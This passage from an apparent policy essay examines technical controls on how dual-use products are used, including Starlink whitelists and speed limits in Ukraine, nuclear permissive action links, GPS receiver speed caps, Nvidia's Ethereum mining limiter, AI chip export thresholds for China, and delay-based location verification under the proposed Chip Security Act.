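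The whitelist also cut off some of the people it was supposed to protect. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico that unregistered terminals belonging to Ukrainian units had stopped working in some places. Others complained that newly registered terminals would not reconnect, and some soldiers feared that registration was a first step toward the state taking equipment they had paid for. SpaceX received updates to the list once a day at first, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine warned in *How to complete Starlink verification* that approval could take up to 48 hours. In another notice, *Commanders at all levels are urged to immediately verify all Starlink terminals*, the ministry asked commanders to submit every terminal their units used for defense.

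Two days without communications can be fatal at the front. But each of these false positives ended once the terminal was on the list, whereas those caused by a speed limit last as long as the limit does.

Russia's need for Starlink may be temporary too. In February Meduza wrote that Russia had not yet begun producing satellites for Rassvet, its planned equivalent. Flynn (2026) reported in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* that by November 6 Ukrainian military intelligence was saying Russia already used Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine. The claim comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and it doesn't establish that Rassvet matches Starlink's speed or coverage. If Rassvet comes close, the whitelist will matter less, even if no more Russian terminals get past it.

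### False registrations

Russia soon tried to get its terminals onto the list. Ukrainian officials alleged in February that Russian soldiers were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals for them. Ukrainians also set up a fake registration service, and Russian troops who asked it for help revealed their locations. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, 31 Ukrainians contacted the service and offered to register terminals for the Russians.

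Some real registrations succeeded. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says that two recruits activated 76 terminals for Russian intelligence, which meant to use them to support missile and drone strikes. In July the SSU detained a man in Dnipro who had arranged the approval of more than 1,000 terminals, all of which it blocked, according to Алєксєєв (2026), *СБУ викрила масштабну схему активації Starlink для росіян*. In November it announced the arrest of two more men, who had registered over 160 terminals between them. It had blocked those too, according to Вакаренко (2026), *СБУ викрила двох агентів РФ, які оформили понад 160 Starlink для росіян*.

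In each of these cases the cryptography may have worked perfectly. SpaceX's network correctly recognized terminals that were on the list, but the list recorded the wrong owners. Ukraine tightened registration in July by requiring two identifying numbers for each terminal, according to ТСН's *В Україні оновили верифікацію Starlink* (2026). The second number can help match a record to the right terminal, but it is not evidence of the owner's loyalties.

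The three cases add up to more than 1,200 terminals, or about 0.6% of the 200,000 in Ukraine in the fall of 2025. This share is not the whitelist's false-negative rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how many terminals Russia tried to use and how many false registrations remain undetected. Neither number is public.

Khimich argues that a platform sold freely to civilians cannot reliably keep hostile users away from its military capabilities, so a government must either restrict civilian sales or accept the risk. He is right that hostile users can get onto the whitelist, but Ukraine found a middle option. Civilians can still buy terminals, and those on the civilian list work only while moving below a set speed. A false registration is therefore more useful to a command post than to a strike drone, unless standard terminals work up to 160 km/h, as reported, which would make the speed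 limit a much weaker barrier. SpaceX can also cut off a terminal once someone discovers the fraud.

### The exemption withdrawn

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starshield accounts began to lose their connections in flight, and nobody had warned the Ukrainian forces. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), the speed limit was first 160 km/h, then fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day before rising again. Militarnyi gives the same range of speeds but a different order, with drones in various units disconnecting at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h and the limit rising to 160 km/h on October 15.

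Oko Gora, a group that compiles public evidence of strikes, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than its daily average for the previous month. One commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. A single day's count is noisy, and the group sees only strikes that leave public evidence, but the drop is consistent with the operators' accounts and with slower drones being easier to shoot down.

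The United States had threatened the week before to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine unless it ended its attacks on Russian oil refineries. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Reuters the order to limit Starshield came from the White House, while sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved. It also reports Musk's statement that the US authorities own and control the Starshield systems. The restriction makes more sense as pressure on Kyiv than as a way to protect the refineries. They are in Russia, where, as the drone specialist quoted by Militarnyi pointed out, Ukrainian forces could not use Starlink anyway.

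The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced on October 24 that connections were stable again above 400 km/h (*Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed*, 2026). But on November 12 President Volodymyr Zelensky reported new "systematic speed restrictions" along the front and in occupied areas (Cook, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*, 2026). SpaceX blamed technical issues (RBC-Ukraine, *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*).

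Two Ukrainian military sources gave Myronyshena (2026) a more specific account on November 27, reported in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. One said the limits existed only over occupied territory and showed a "political decision". The other said some missions had suffered extremely high drone losses and the military had canceled others. A fault would be unlikely to follow the edge of the occupied zone by chance, but a mistake in the settings for that area could produce the same pattern, so the sources' evidence does not prove intent.

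The United States already barred Ukraine from using Starshield against targets inside Russia. Part of Zelensky's complaint in *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) is that extending restrictions to occupied Ukraine partly treats that land as no longer Ukrainian.

The limits on Starshield used the same proxies as the restrictions of January and February: speed, place and the identity of the account. In February, restrictions based on these proxies kept Russian drones off the network at Ukraine's request. In October, they slowed Ukrainian drones against Ukraine's wishes, which was possible because the special accounts identified Ukrainian military users. Whoever controls a network that can identify its users can enforce any purpose they choose, and Ukraine does not control Starshield.

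### Codes for nuclear weapons

Some weapons have the check built in, so it works without a network. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries, where allied forces were to deliver some of them in a war and where the weapons might have only a few American guards. The early PALs were combination locks. Later ones take longer codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

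As publicly described, a PAL checks a code without issuing a fresh challenge, so anyone who obtains the current code can use it. Like a Starlink terminal's key, the code establishes authority but does not restrict what the weapon is used for, and the PAL does not check the target. This matters less than it would for a general capability, because a nuclear weapon has very few uses and the main question about any of them is whether the president has authorized it.

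PALs also have advantages that most purpose restrictions lack. The legitimate users are few and trained, their government controls the codes, and a thief cannot buy copies of the weapon to practice on. The designers could put the lock deep inside the mechanism, where removing it would probably ruin the weapon.

False positives are intensely feared because a weapon that fails to arm when the president orders it is useless as a deterrent. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had so disliked a related lock on its Minuteman missiles that it kept the codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. If Blair was right, the people in charge of the lock had made it pointless even though the lock itself was sound.

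Some American nuclear weapons have a second kind of safeguard that comes closer to checking use. Sensors keep the warhead from arming until it has gone through the physical conditions of a normal delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch, so a warhead sitting in a truck will not arm. The sensors work as a proxy because the intended use of a warhead has a distinctive physical signature, which is true of few general-purpose products.

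### Signed firmware and approved parts

Commercial drones use cryptography mainly to control their software and accessories. Before releasing an update to a drone's firmware, its built-in software, the maker uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the whole file. The drone checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses the update if even one character has changed. This check requires no secret, so taking a drone apart does not reveal the private key.

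Signed firmware restricts purpose only indirectly. The signature proves that the maker issued the software, which protects any restrictions the maker included, such as DJI's location limits. Without signature checks, an owner could install a version that lacked them. But the program that checks signatures can have flaws. Schiller and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, found 16 vulnerabilities in DJI products, some of which gave an attacker enough control of a drone to disable its safeguards. They told DJI before publishing, and the company fixed the flaws, but the fixes protect only drones whose owners install them.

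Makers can authenticate hardware in a similar way. Printer companies put chips in ink cartridges so that a printer can detect and reject other brands, and a drone can check a battery or camera by the same means. In 2018 DJI introduced a development kit for outside companies building cameras, sensors and other equipment for its larger drones. A developer registers with DJI and receives credentials, which the equipment's software sends to the drone. The equipment can then exchange data with the drone and appear in the pilot's controls.

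There is little public evidence on whether such checks prevent harm. DJI's developer documents present the interface as a way to make equipment compatible, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how many harmful payloads, if any, an authentication requirement has stopped. Companies also earn money from the parts they approve, so the existence of a check is weak evidence that anyone designed it for safety.

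### What a drone can learn about its load

Authentication needs two parties that can communicate. A camera with a chip can answer a challenge, but a parcel, a bottle of medicine or a block of explosive has no key and no way to reply. A drone could withhold power or data from a device until it receives a valid answer, but this would not stop a passive load, which needs neither. The drone also cannot treat a missing reply as a sign of an unauthorized payload, because an empty mount does not reply either.

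The drone can still learn something from physics. When it hovers, the thrust $T$ of its rotors balances the total weight, so

$$m_{\text{load}}=\frac{T}{g}-m_{\text{drone}},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A drone that can estimate its thrust can therefore estimate the mass of its load, and the way it tilts gives some idea of whether the load is balanced. Some delivery drones measure this directly. DJI's FlyCart 30, for example, has sensors for weight and center of gravity in its cargo case, which help the operator to load it safely.

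A payload's weight is a poor indicator of its purpose, however. Half a kilogram of insulin and half a kilogram of fentanyl have the same effect on a drone's rotors. If the weights of legitimate and harmful loads have the same probability distribution, the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, and a more accurate scale would not increase it. A drone that refused all loads would avoid the problem, but it could not make deliveries or carry accessories that lack a chip.

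A delivery company could do better by having its staff inspect a parcel, lock it in a container with an electronic seal, and program the drone to fly only after authenticating the seal. The seal would prove that this was the container the staff had closed. All of the drone's information about the contents would come from whoever packed the container, much as all of SpaceX's information about the owner of a Ukrainian terminal comes from whoever registered it.

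## Performance caps on exported and repurposed components

A satellite-navigation receiver in a ballistic missile reaches 600 meters per second, a speed it would never reach in a car. A manufacturer can therefore program its receivers to stop working at that speed and sell them to drivers everywhere without making them less useful for driving. To set a performance cap like this one, the maker or a government finds a measurable level of performance that the unwanted use requires and the intended use does not, and allows general sale only of versions that stay below it.

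A performance cap works only if legitimate and illegitimate uses require sufficiently different levels of performance. If every legitimate use requires less than the cap and every illegitimate use requires more, the cap blocks no legitimate uses and allows no illegitimate ones. If the requirements of both groups have the same distribution, the share of legitimate uses blocked and the share of illegitimate uses allowed add up to 100% wherever the cap is set, and the only remedy is to cap some other quantity.

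Capping performance assumes that a component which falls short is useless. This is true of a receiver that cuts out in mid-flight, but much less true of a computer chip, because a buyer who finds one chip too slow can often buy several.

### Navigation receivers

For years, American export rules set the limits for civilian GPS receivers at an altitude of 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and a speed of 1,000 knots (about 515 m/s). Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV* reproduces the old entry in the government's list of controlled military goods, which covered receivers designed to give results above that altitude "and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". Engineers still call these figures the CoCom limits, after the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. The American GPS industry reportedly proposed them in 1991, during talks about missiles.

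The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal association of 35 countries that coordinate their missile-related exports, uses a similar threshold. It controls receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can navigate at more than 600 m/s. Kim (2022) shows in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* how American rules apply this threshold to both military and civilian receivers, and the entries he lists omit the older pair of figures. According to Inside GNSS's *ITAR Controls on Military GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016), the munitions rules do not cover most civilian equipment.

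Basic physics explains why speed is a good proxy here. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that leaves its powered phase at speed $v$ and the best angle has a range of $R=v^2/g$. The MTCR's strictest controls start at a range of 300 km, which requires

$$v=\sqrt{gR}=\sqrt{9.8\times 300{,}000}\approx 1{,}700\text{ m/s}.$$

At 600 m/s the missile would cover only about 37 km. An airliner cruises at about 250 m/s, so a speed cap could be well above what the airliner needs and still limit the missile to a short range.

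The cap also limits a receiver's usefulness for guiding ballistic missiles. Dennis Gormley and Scott McMahon studied missile exports in the mid-1990s, when most ballistic missiles in developing countries had a typical error of 1,000 to 2,000 meters. They estimated that satellite corrections might reduce this to 200 or 300 meters, but only if the missile received them before its main engine cut off. A receiver that stops working at 600 m/s can't provide corrections for the rest of that phase.

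However, the cap is a firmware setting, not a physical limit. MTCR (2017), a handbook to the regime's control list, warns that inspectors therefore cannot always tell a controlled receiver from an uncontrolled one by looking. A mailing-list message by Adams (1996) quotes the small print for a receiver rated to 1,000 knots, which offered American customers options up to 25,000 knots. The cap also works only if every supplier applies it, and the handbook lists China, which is not a member of the regime, among the countries that produce such receivers. Gormley and McMahon credit the regime as a whole with helping to derail some ballistic missile programs, but there is no public estimate of how much the receiver limits contributed.

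### Balloons, satellites and cruise missiles

The old American rule joined its altitude and speed limits with "and", which mattered a great deal to balloonists. A scientific balloon goes very high but climbs at only a few meters per second, so a receiver that stops only when it is both too high and too fast will work all the way up. McGaw (2013), in *GPS at 60,000 feet*, a mailing-list discussion, wrote that his NASA balloon project used commercial receivers at up to 120,000 feet for this reason.

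Some manufacturers programmed the limits with "or" instead. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes a Trimble receiver that cuts off above 1,000 knots or above 18,000 meters, and keeps resetting itself until it is back within the limits. On a flight like McGaw's, the receiver would be useless for the upper half of the climb. The rule did not require this stricter cutoff, which adds little protection because a long-range ballistic missile flies both high and fast. Presumably manufacturers preferred losing a few balloonists as customers to risking a breach of export law. Another engineer in the discussion with McGaw said that the Swiss maker u-blox had set its altitude limit at 50,000 meters, which is higher than scientific balloons go.

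Satellites are a harder case because they move at nearly 8 km/s in low orbit, so any speed limit that blocks ballistic missiles also blocks them. Governments deal with satellite builders through licensing, and Kim notes that American companies can send spacecraft receivers to 37 allied countries under a license exception. Licensing is workable when the legitimate users above the cap are few and easy to identify.

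Performance caps don't work against cruise missiles, which fly like airplanes, on wings and under power, many of them at about the speed of an airliner. A receiver that works in an airliner will therefore work in one of these missiles too. Gormley and McMahon describe the structures, engines, autopilots and navigation systems of manned aircraft as essentially interchangeable with those of cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2002) listed navigation systems among the cruise missile parts that anyone could buy commercially. The regime exempts manned aircraft, and Gormley and McMahon thought it unrealistic to restrict the trade in aircraft technology enough to keep it out of cruise missiles.

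The Pentagon tried capping accuracy as well. It deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, increasing the error from about 30 meters to about 100. But sailors, surveyors and pilots want accuracy as much as missile builders do, so the cap greatly hindered legitimate users. Gormley and McMahon reported in the 1990s that growing civilian use might force the Pentagon to drop the cap, and President Clinton ended it in May 2000.

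### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 video gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Ethereum then relied on miners, whose computers made enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle in return for new coins. Each guess required computing a hash, a scrambled summary of some data, so a miner's income depended on the card's hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

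The American chip designer Nvidia limited its graphics cards only when they were mining Ethereum. Mining needed fast memory, as games do, so making the cards slower in general would have slowed games too. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the software drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia didn't publish the attributes. A spokesman quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

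If a card uses the same power at half the hash rate, the miner's profit falls by more than half, because the electricity cost stays the same. Suppose a $600 card earns $6 a day and uses $1 of electricity. It pays for itself in 120 days. At half speed it earns $3 a day and takes 300 days. But if the price of the currency then doubles, the limited card pays for itself in 120 days. Nvidia set the cap as a fraction of the hash rate, so how well it deterred miners depended on the currency's price, which Nvidia did not control.

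Nvidia also offered miners a separate product, the CMP line, which had no display outputs and so was no use to gamers. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* reported that the fastest CMP card managed 86 MH/s on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080, a gaming card already on the market, managed 98 MH/s on 224 watts. AnandTech concluded that the mining cards would make financial sense only if they were very cheap. Miners therefore had good reason to keep buying gaming cards, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* explained that the limiter did not apply to cards Nvidia had already sold.

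The limiter had little effect on gamers, since a game has no reason to run Ethereum's algorithm. Its weakness, as ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* pointed out, was that it responded only to Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives, so it did not slow the mining of other currencies. Within weeks a news report, *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, described cards running at 45 to 50 MH/s, but added that they appeared to be mining a different currency, in which case the miners had not broken the limiter.

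In March 2021, Nvidia admitted that a driver for developers "inadvertently included code used for internal development" which removed the cap on some RTX 3060 systems, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the cap. The handshake did not prevent the mistake because the faulty driver was genuine Nvidia software.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of several faster cards. By late summer, mining programs had recovered about 70% of full speed on some of them, which would make the payback time in the example above 188 days. In May 2022 a mining company announced software that restored full speed on most limited cards. That September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which ended the use Nvidia had been trying to prevent.

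The limiter thus worked fully for some months and partly for about a year. That could have been useful, since the mining demand it targeted lasted only about 19 months from the first card's launch. But there seems to be no public measurement of how many cards it moved from miners to gamers, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling the two groups separate products.

### AI chips for China

The United States has used performance caps on AI chips since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. Its stated concerns included military modernization and weapons development. The rule covered chips that exceeded two thresholds at once:

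- **Link speed:** the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
- **Processing performance:** the chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a limit on link speed was meant to make it harder to combine chips into a supercomputer. But a chip had to exceed both thresholds to fall under the rule, and Nvidia could therefore comply by lowering either. It lowered the link speed and kept the processing performance. The A800 was a modified A100 and the H800 a modified H100, as these approximate figures for the standard data-center versions show:

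| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing performance | Memory speed (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 600 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 400 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 900 | 15,800 | 4,800 |

The export rule for GPS receivers covered only those that worked both above a set altitude and above a set speed. This exempted balloonists and did little to weaken the control on long-range missiles, which have to fly both high and fast. The chip rule also applied only when two limits were exceeded, one on communication speed and one on computing performance, so a chip that communicated slowly could escape the rule and still be very good at calculating.

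Suppose that during training a group of H100s spends one hour exchanging data for every five hours calculating. H800s have slower links, so the exchange would take 900/400 as long, or 2.25 hours. If the chips can't calculate while they wait, six hours of work would become 7.25, an increase of about 21%. A buyer could make up for that with a moderately larger cluster or accept the longer training time.

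The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 language model, it reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had designed the model and its training around the slower links, and V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time.

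This shows that the H800's cap did not prevent the training of a strong model, but not that chip controls had no effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The H800s were also only part of its supply. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that DeepSeek relied on a mix of chips bought before the bans, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware.

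The Commerce Department had already changed the rule in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It kept the processing threshold of 4,800 and added lower ones, starting at 2,400 and 1,600, for chips with a high performance density, meaning a lot of processing for their area. The lower thresholds were meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips into the equivalent of a big one.

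Nvidia responded with the H20. Its processing performance was 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit and about 15% of the H100's. Its links were as fast as the H100's and its memory was faster, since the rule limited neither. This made it poor for training models but good for running trained ones. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, a chip has to read most of the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can generate text. If it has to read 70 gigabytes each time, an H100 can produce at most 48 words or parts of words per second, and an H20 at most 57. The export-compliant chip was therefore better at this task, which became more important in late 2024 as companies released models that reason at length before answering.

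In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. Under a rule issued in January 2026, license applications for China are reviewed case by case if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. Both chips qualify, although the H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the previous rule.

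The US has approved many AI chip sales to China, but deliveries have been slow. Records that a House committee released in November show licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). American reluctance doesn't seem to explain the delay, since Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

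China has also been limiting imports of the chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes scrutiny in both Beijing and Washington. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under China's own case-by-case import licenses. By then Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market.

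### How far apart the needs are

The width of the gap differs enormously between these cases:

| Component and capped quantity | What the wanted use needs | What the unwanted use needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation receiver, speed | About 250 m/s for an airliner | About 1,700 m/s for a 300 km ballistic missile, but only about 250 m/s for many cruise missiles |
| Graphics card, Ethereum hash rate | None for a game | As much as is profitable |
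| AI chip, processing performance | As much as the buyer can afford | As much as the buyer can afford |

In principle, Nvidia's limiter had the widest gap between what permitted and restricted uses require, because gamers do not need to compute Ethereum hashes. But the card had to detect mining before it could apply the cap, and miners controlled the software it had to detect. A speed cap on a satellite navigation receiver is easier to enforce because the receiver already computes its speed to navigate, and a missile cannot avoid the cap by flying slowly and still reach a distant target.

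Civilian and military uses of AI hardly differ in the kind of chips they need. A Chinese company training a chatbot and a military laboratory training a model for intelligence analysis want the same chips, and both would like more of them, so a cap on each chip's performance raises costs for both. Matching the processing performance of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, so even at half the price per chip, the same amount of calculation would cost over three times as much, before counting the extra electricity and networking. That may be a good way to slow down a rival country's whole AI industry, and CSIS thinks the controls can delay China's progress without decisively blocking it. But the cap is a very blunt way to restrict what chips are used for, since nearly all legitimate users in China face the same limit.

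Ten slow chips can also do much of the work of a fast one, whereas ten receivers that stop working at 600 m/s are no more useful to a missile than one. A cap on each chip's performance therefore achieves little without some limit on how many chips the buyer gets. James puts the American allowance for H200s at up to 100,000 for each Chinese company, which is 49 times the number of H800s in the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. The two chips have about the same processing performance. Most of that allowance has to stay outside mainland China, so the restriction now depends more on the number and location of the chips than on their speed.

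## Verifying where AI chips are

The US government has no dependable way to locate exported AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, can check the paperwork for a sale and visit the buyer's data center, but it can't easily tell whether the chips stay there afterward. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass in December 2026, would require a further check on exported chips. Nvidia already has software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal.

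### The scale of smuggling

Smuggling is hidden, so estimates of how many AI chips reach China illegally are very rough. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by CNAS, a Washington think tank, that about 100,000 controlled chips entered China illegally in 2024. Depending on the assumptions, the number could be from tens of thousands to a million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, gives a figure of 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, for the same year.

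Prosecutions provide firmer evidence. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) puts the servers' value at $2.5 billion or more. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In October, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reported an arrest over another $300 million of servers, which prosecutors say went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

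Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven defendants in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The $974 million is less than the figure for Super Micro alone, so the two numbers probably measure different things. The first may cover only hardware traced to China, and the second everything sold to a suspect buyer. The $974 million is also only 14% to 19% of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2024. If that estimate is even roughly right, these four cases cover a small part of the trade.

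Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to a Senate committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

In the cases Faisal describes, front companies bought the chips legally from American suppliers, and brokers in Southeast Asia then rerouted them, so a check at the time of sale would have found nothing wrong. Later inspections can also fail. The Super Micro defendants allegedly built dummy servers to fool auditors, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor. Counting boxes and reading labels does not verify which chips are inside, because labels are easy to copy.

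### Measuring distance by delay

The leading proposal for verifying a chip's location uses a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip returns an answer signed with its secret key, as satellite terminals do to authenticate themselves. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark. Satellite navigation is not much help, because its signals often can't get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

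If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, then the distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip satisfies

$$d\leq \frac{vt}{2}.$$

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the limit is 1,500 km. The 1,000 km limit is suitable for an ordinary connection, but radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so only the 1,500 km limit is guaranteed.

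The measured time also includes delays such as queues at routers, detours in the cable route and the time the chip needs to compute its signature. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit at fiber speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed. For a chip 300 km away, the round trip through a straight fiber would take 3 milliseconds. With another 5 milliseconds of delay, the test would show only that the chip is within 800 km, or 1,200 km using the guaranteed limit at vacuum speed. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply can tighten the limit. Using more landmarks can also narrow down the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

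Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says about 50 miles. Twenty miles corresponds to a third of a millisecond in fiber, so accuracy that fine requires landmarks close to the data center and very little unexplained delay.

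Enforcing an export ban often takes much less precision. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a landmark there that receives a reply within 12 milliseconds can rule out both Hainan and the more distant Chinese mainland. Hanoi is harder because it is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

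A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so the test can show that a chip is near a landmark but never that it is far away. AI Frontiers points out that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously large range of possible locations. A poor connection would do the same, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

The test locates whatever device holds the secret key, which is the right chip only if nobody has extracted the key. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. A well-equipped government might still manage to extract it, but having to break into each chip in a laboratory would make smuggling much more expensive than just changing the shipping address.

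### The Chip Security Act

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. The original bill required a location check on advanced chips subject to export controls. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those in the original:

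| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favors them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to 2 years after the assessment |

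The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. It could require delay-based checks, but periodic audits at the buyer's site or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips would also count. These options make the rule workable for data centers with no internet connection, which could not reply to a landmark. They also mean that the Act could become law without delay-based checks ever being used. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that buyers could hide the evidence before a visit they expect. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that this risk is not just theoretical.

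The bill's most important limit is a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This only prevents the government from using the Act to demand such mechanisms. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the clause but overstates it by saying that the Act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms.

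Under this clause, a smuggled chip would keep working in China. The Act would help investigators identify a violation but wouldn't physically prevent it, so it would be more like the broadcast license plates on American drones than DJI's old no-fly zones. It could still deter the resellers and brokers who handle the chips on the way, since they are often in countries where police can arrest them and they need suppliers to keep selling to them.

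Congressional leaders plan to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed. As of December 4, the Act was not yet law, and congressional leaders had not released the final text.

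### Nvidia's location software

Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported on December 10, 2025 that Nvidia had built software to verify where its chips are. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* explains that the software estimates which country a chip is in from signed data sent by the chip and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software as a tool for data centers to monitor their equipment. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it could not control the machines that ran it, according to TechRound.

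Optional location-reporting software is nearly useless against smugglers, who can choose not to install it. If only some honest customers install it, a chip that never reports its location could belong to a smuggler or to an honest customer without the software. A chip's failure to report is suspicious only if every lawful owner must report.

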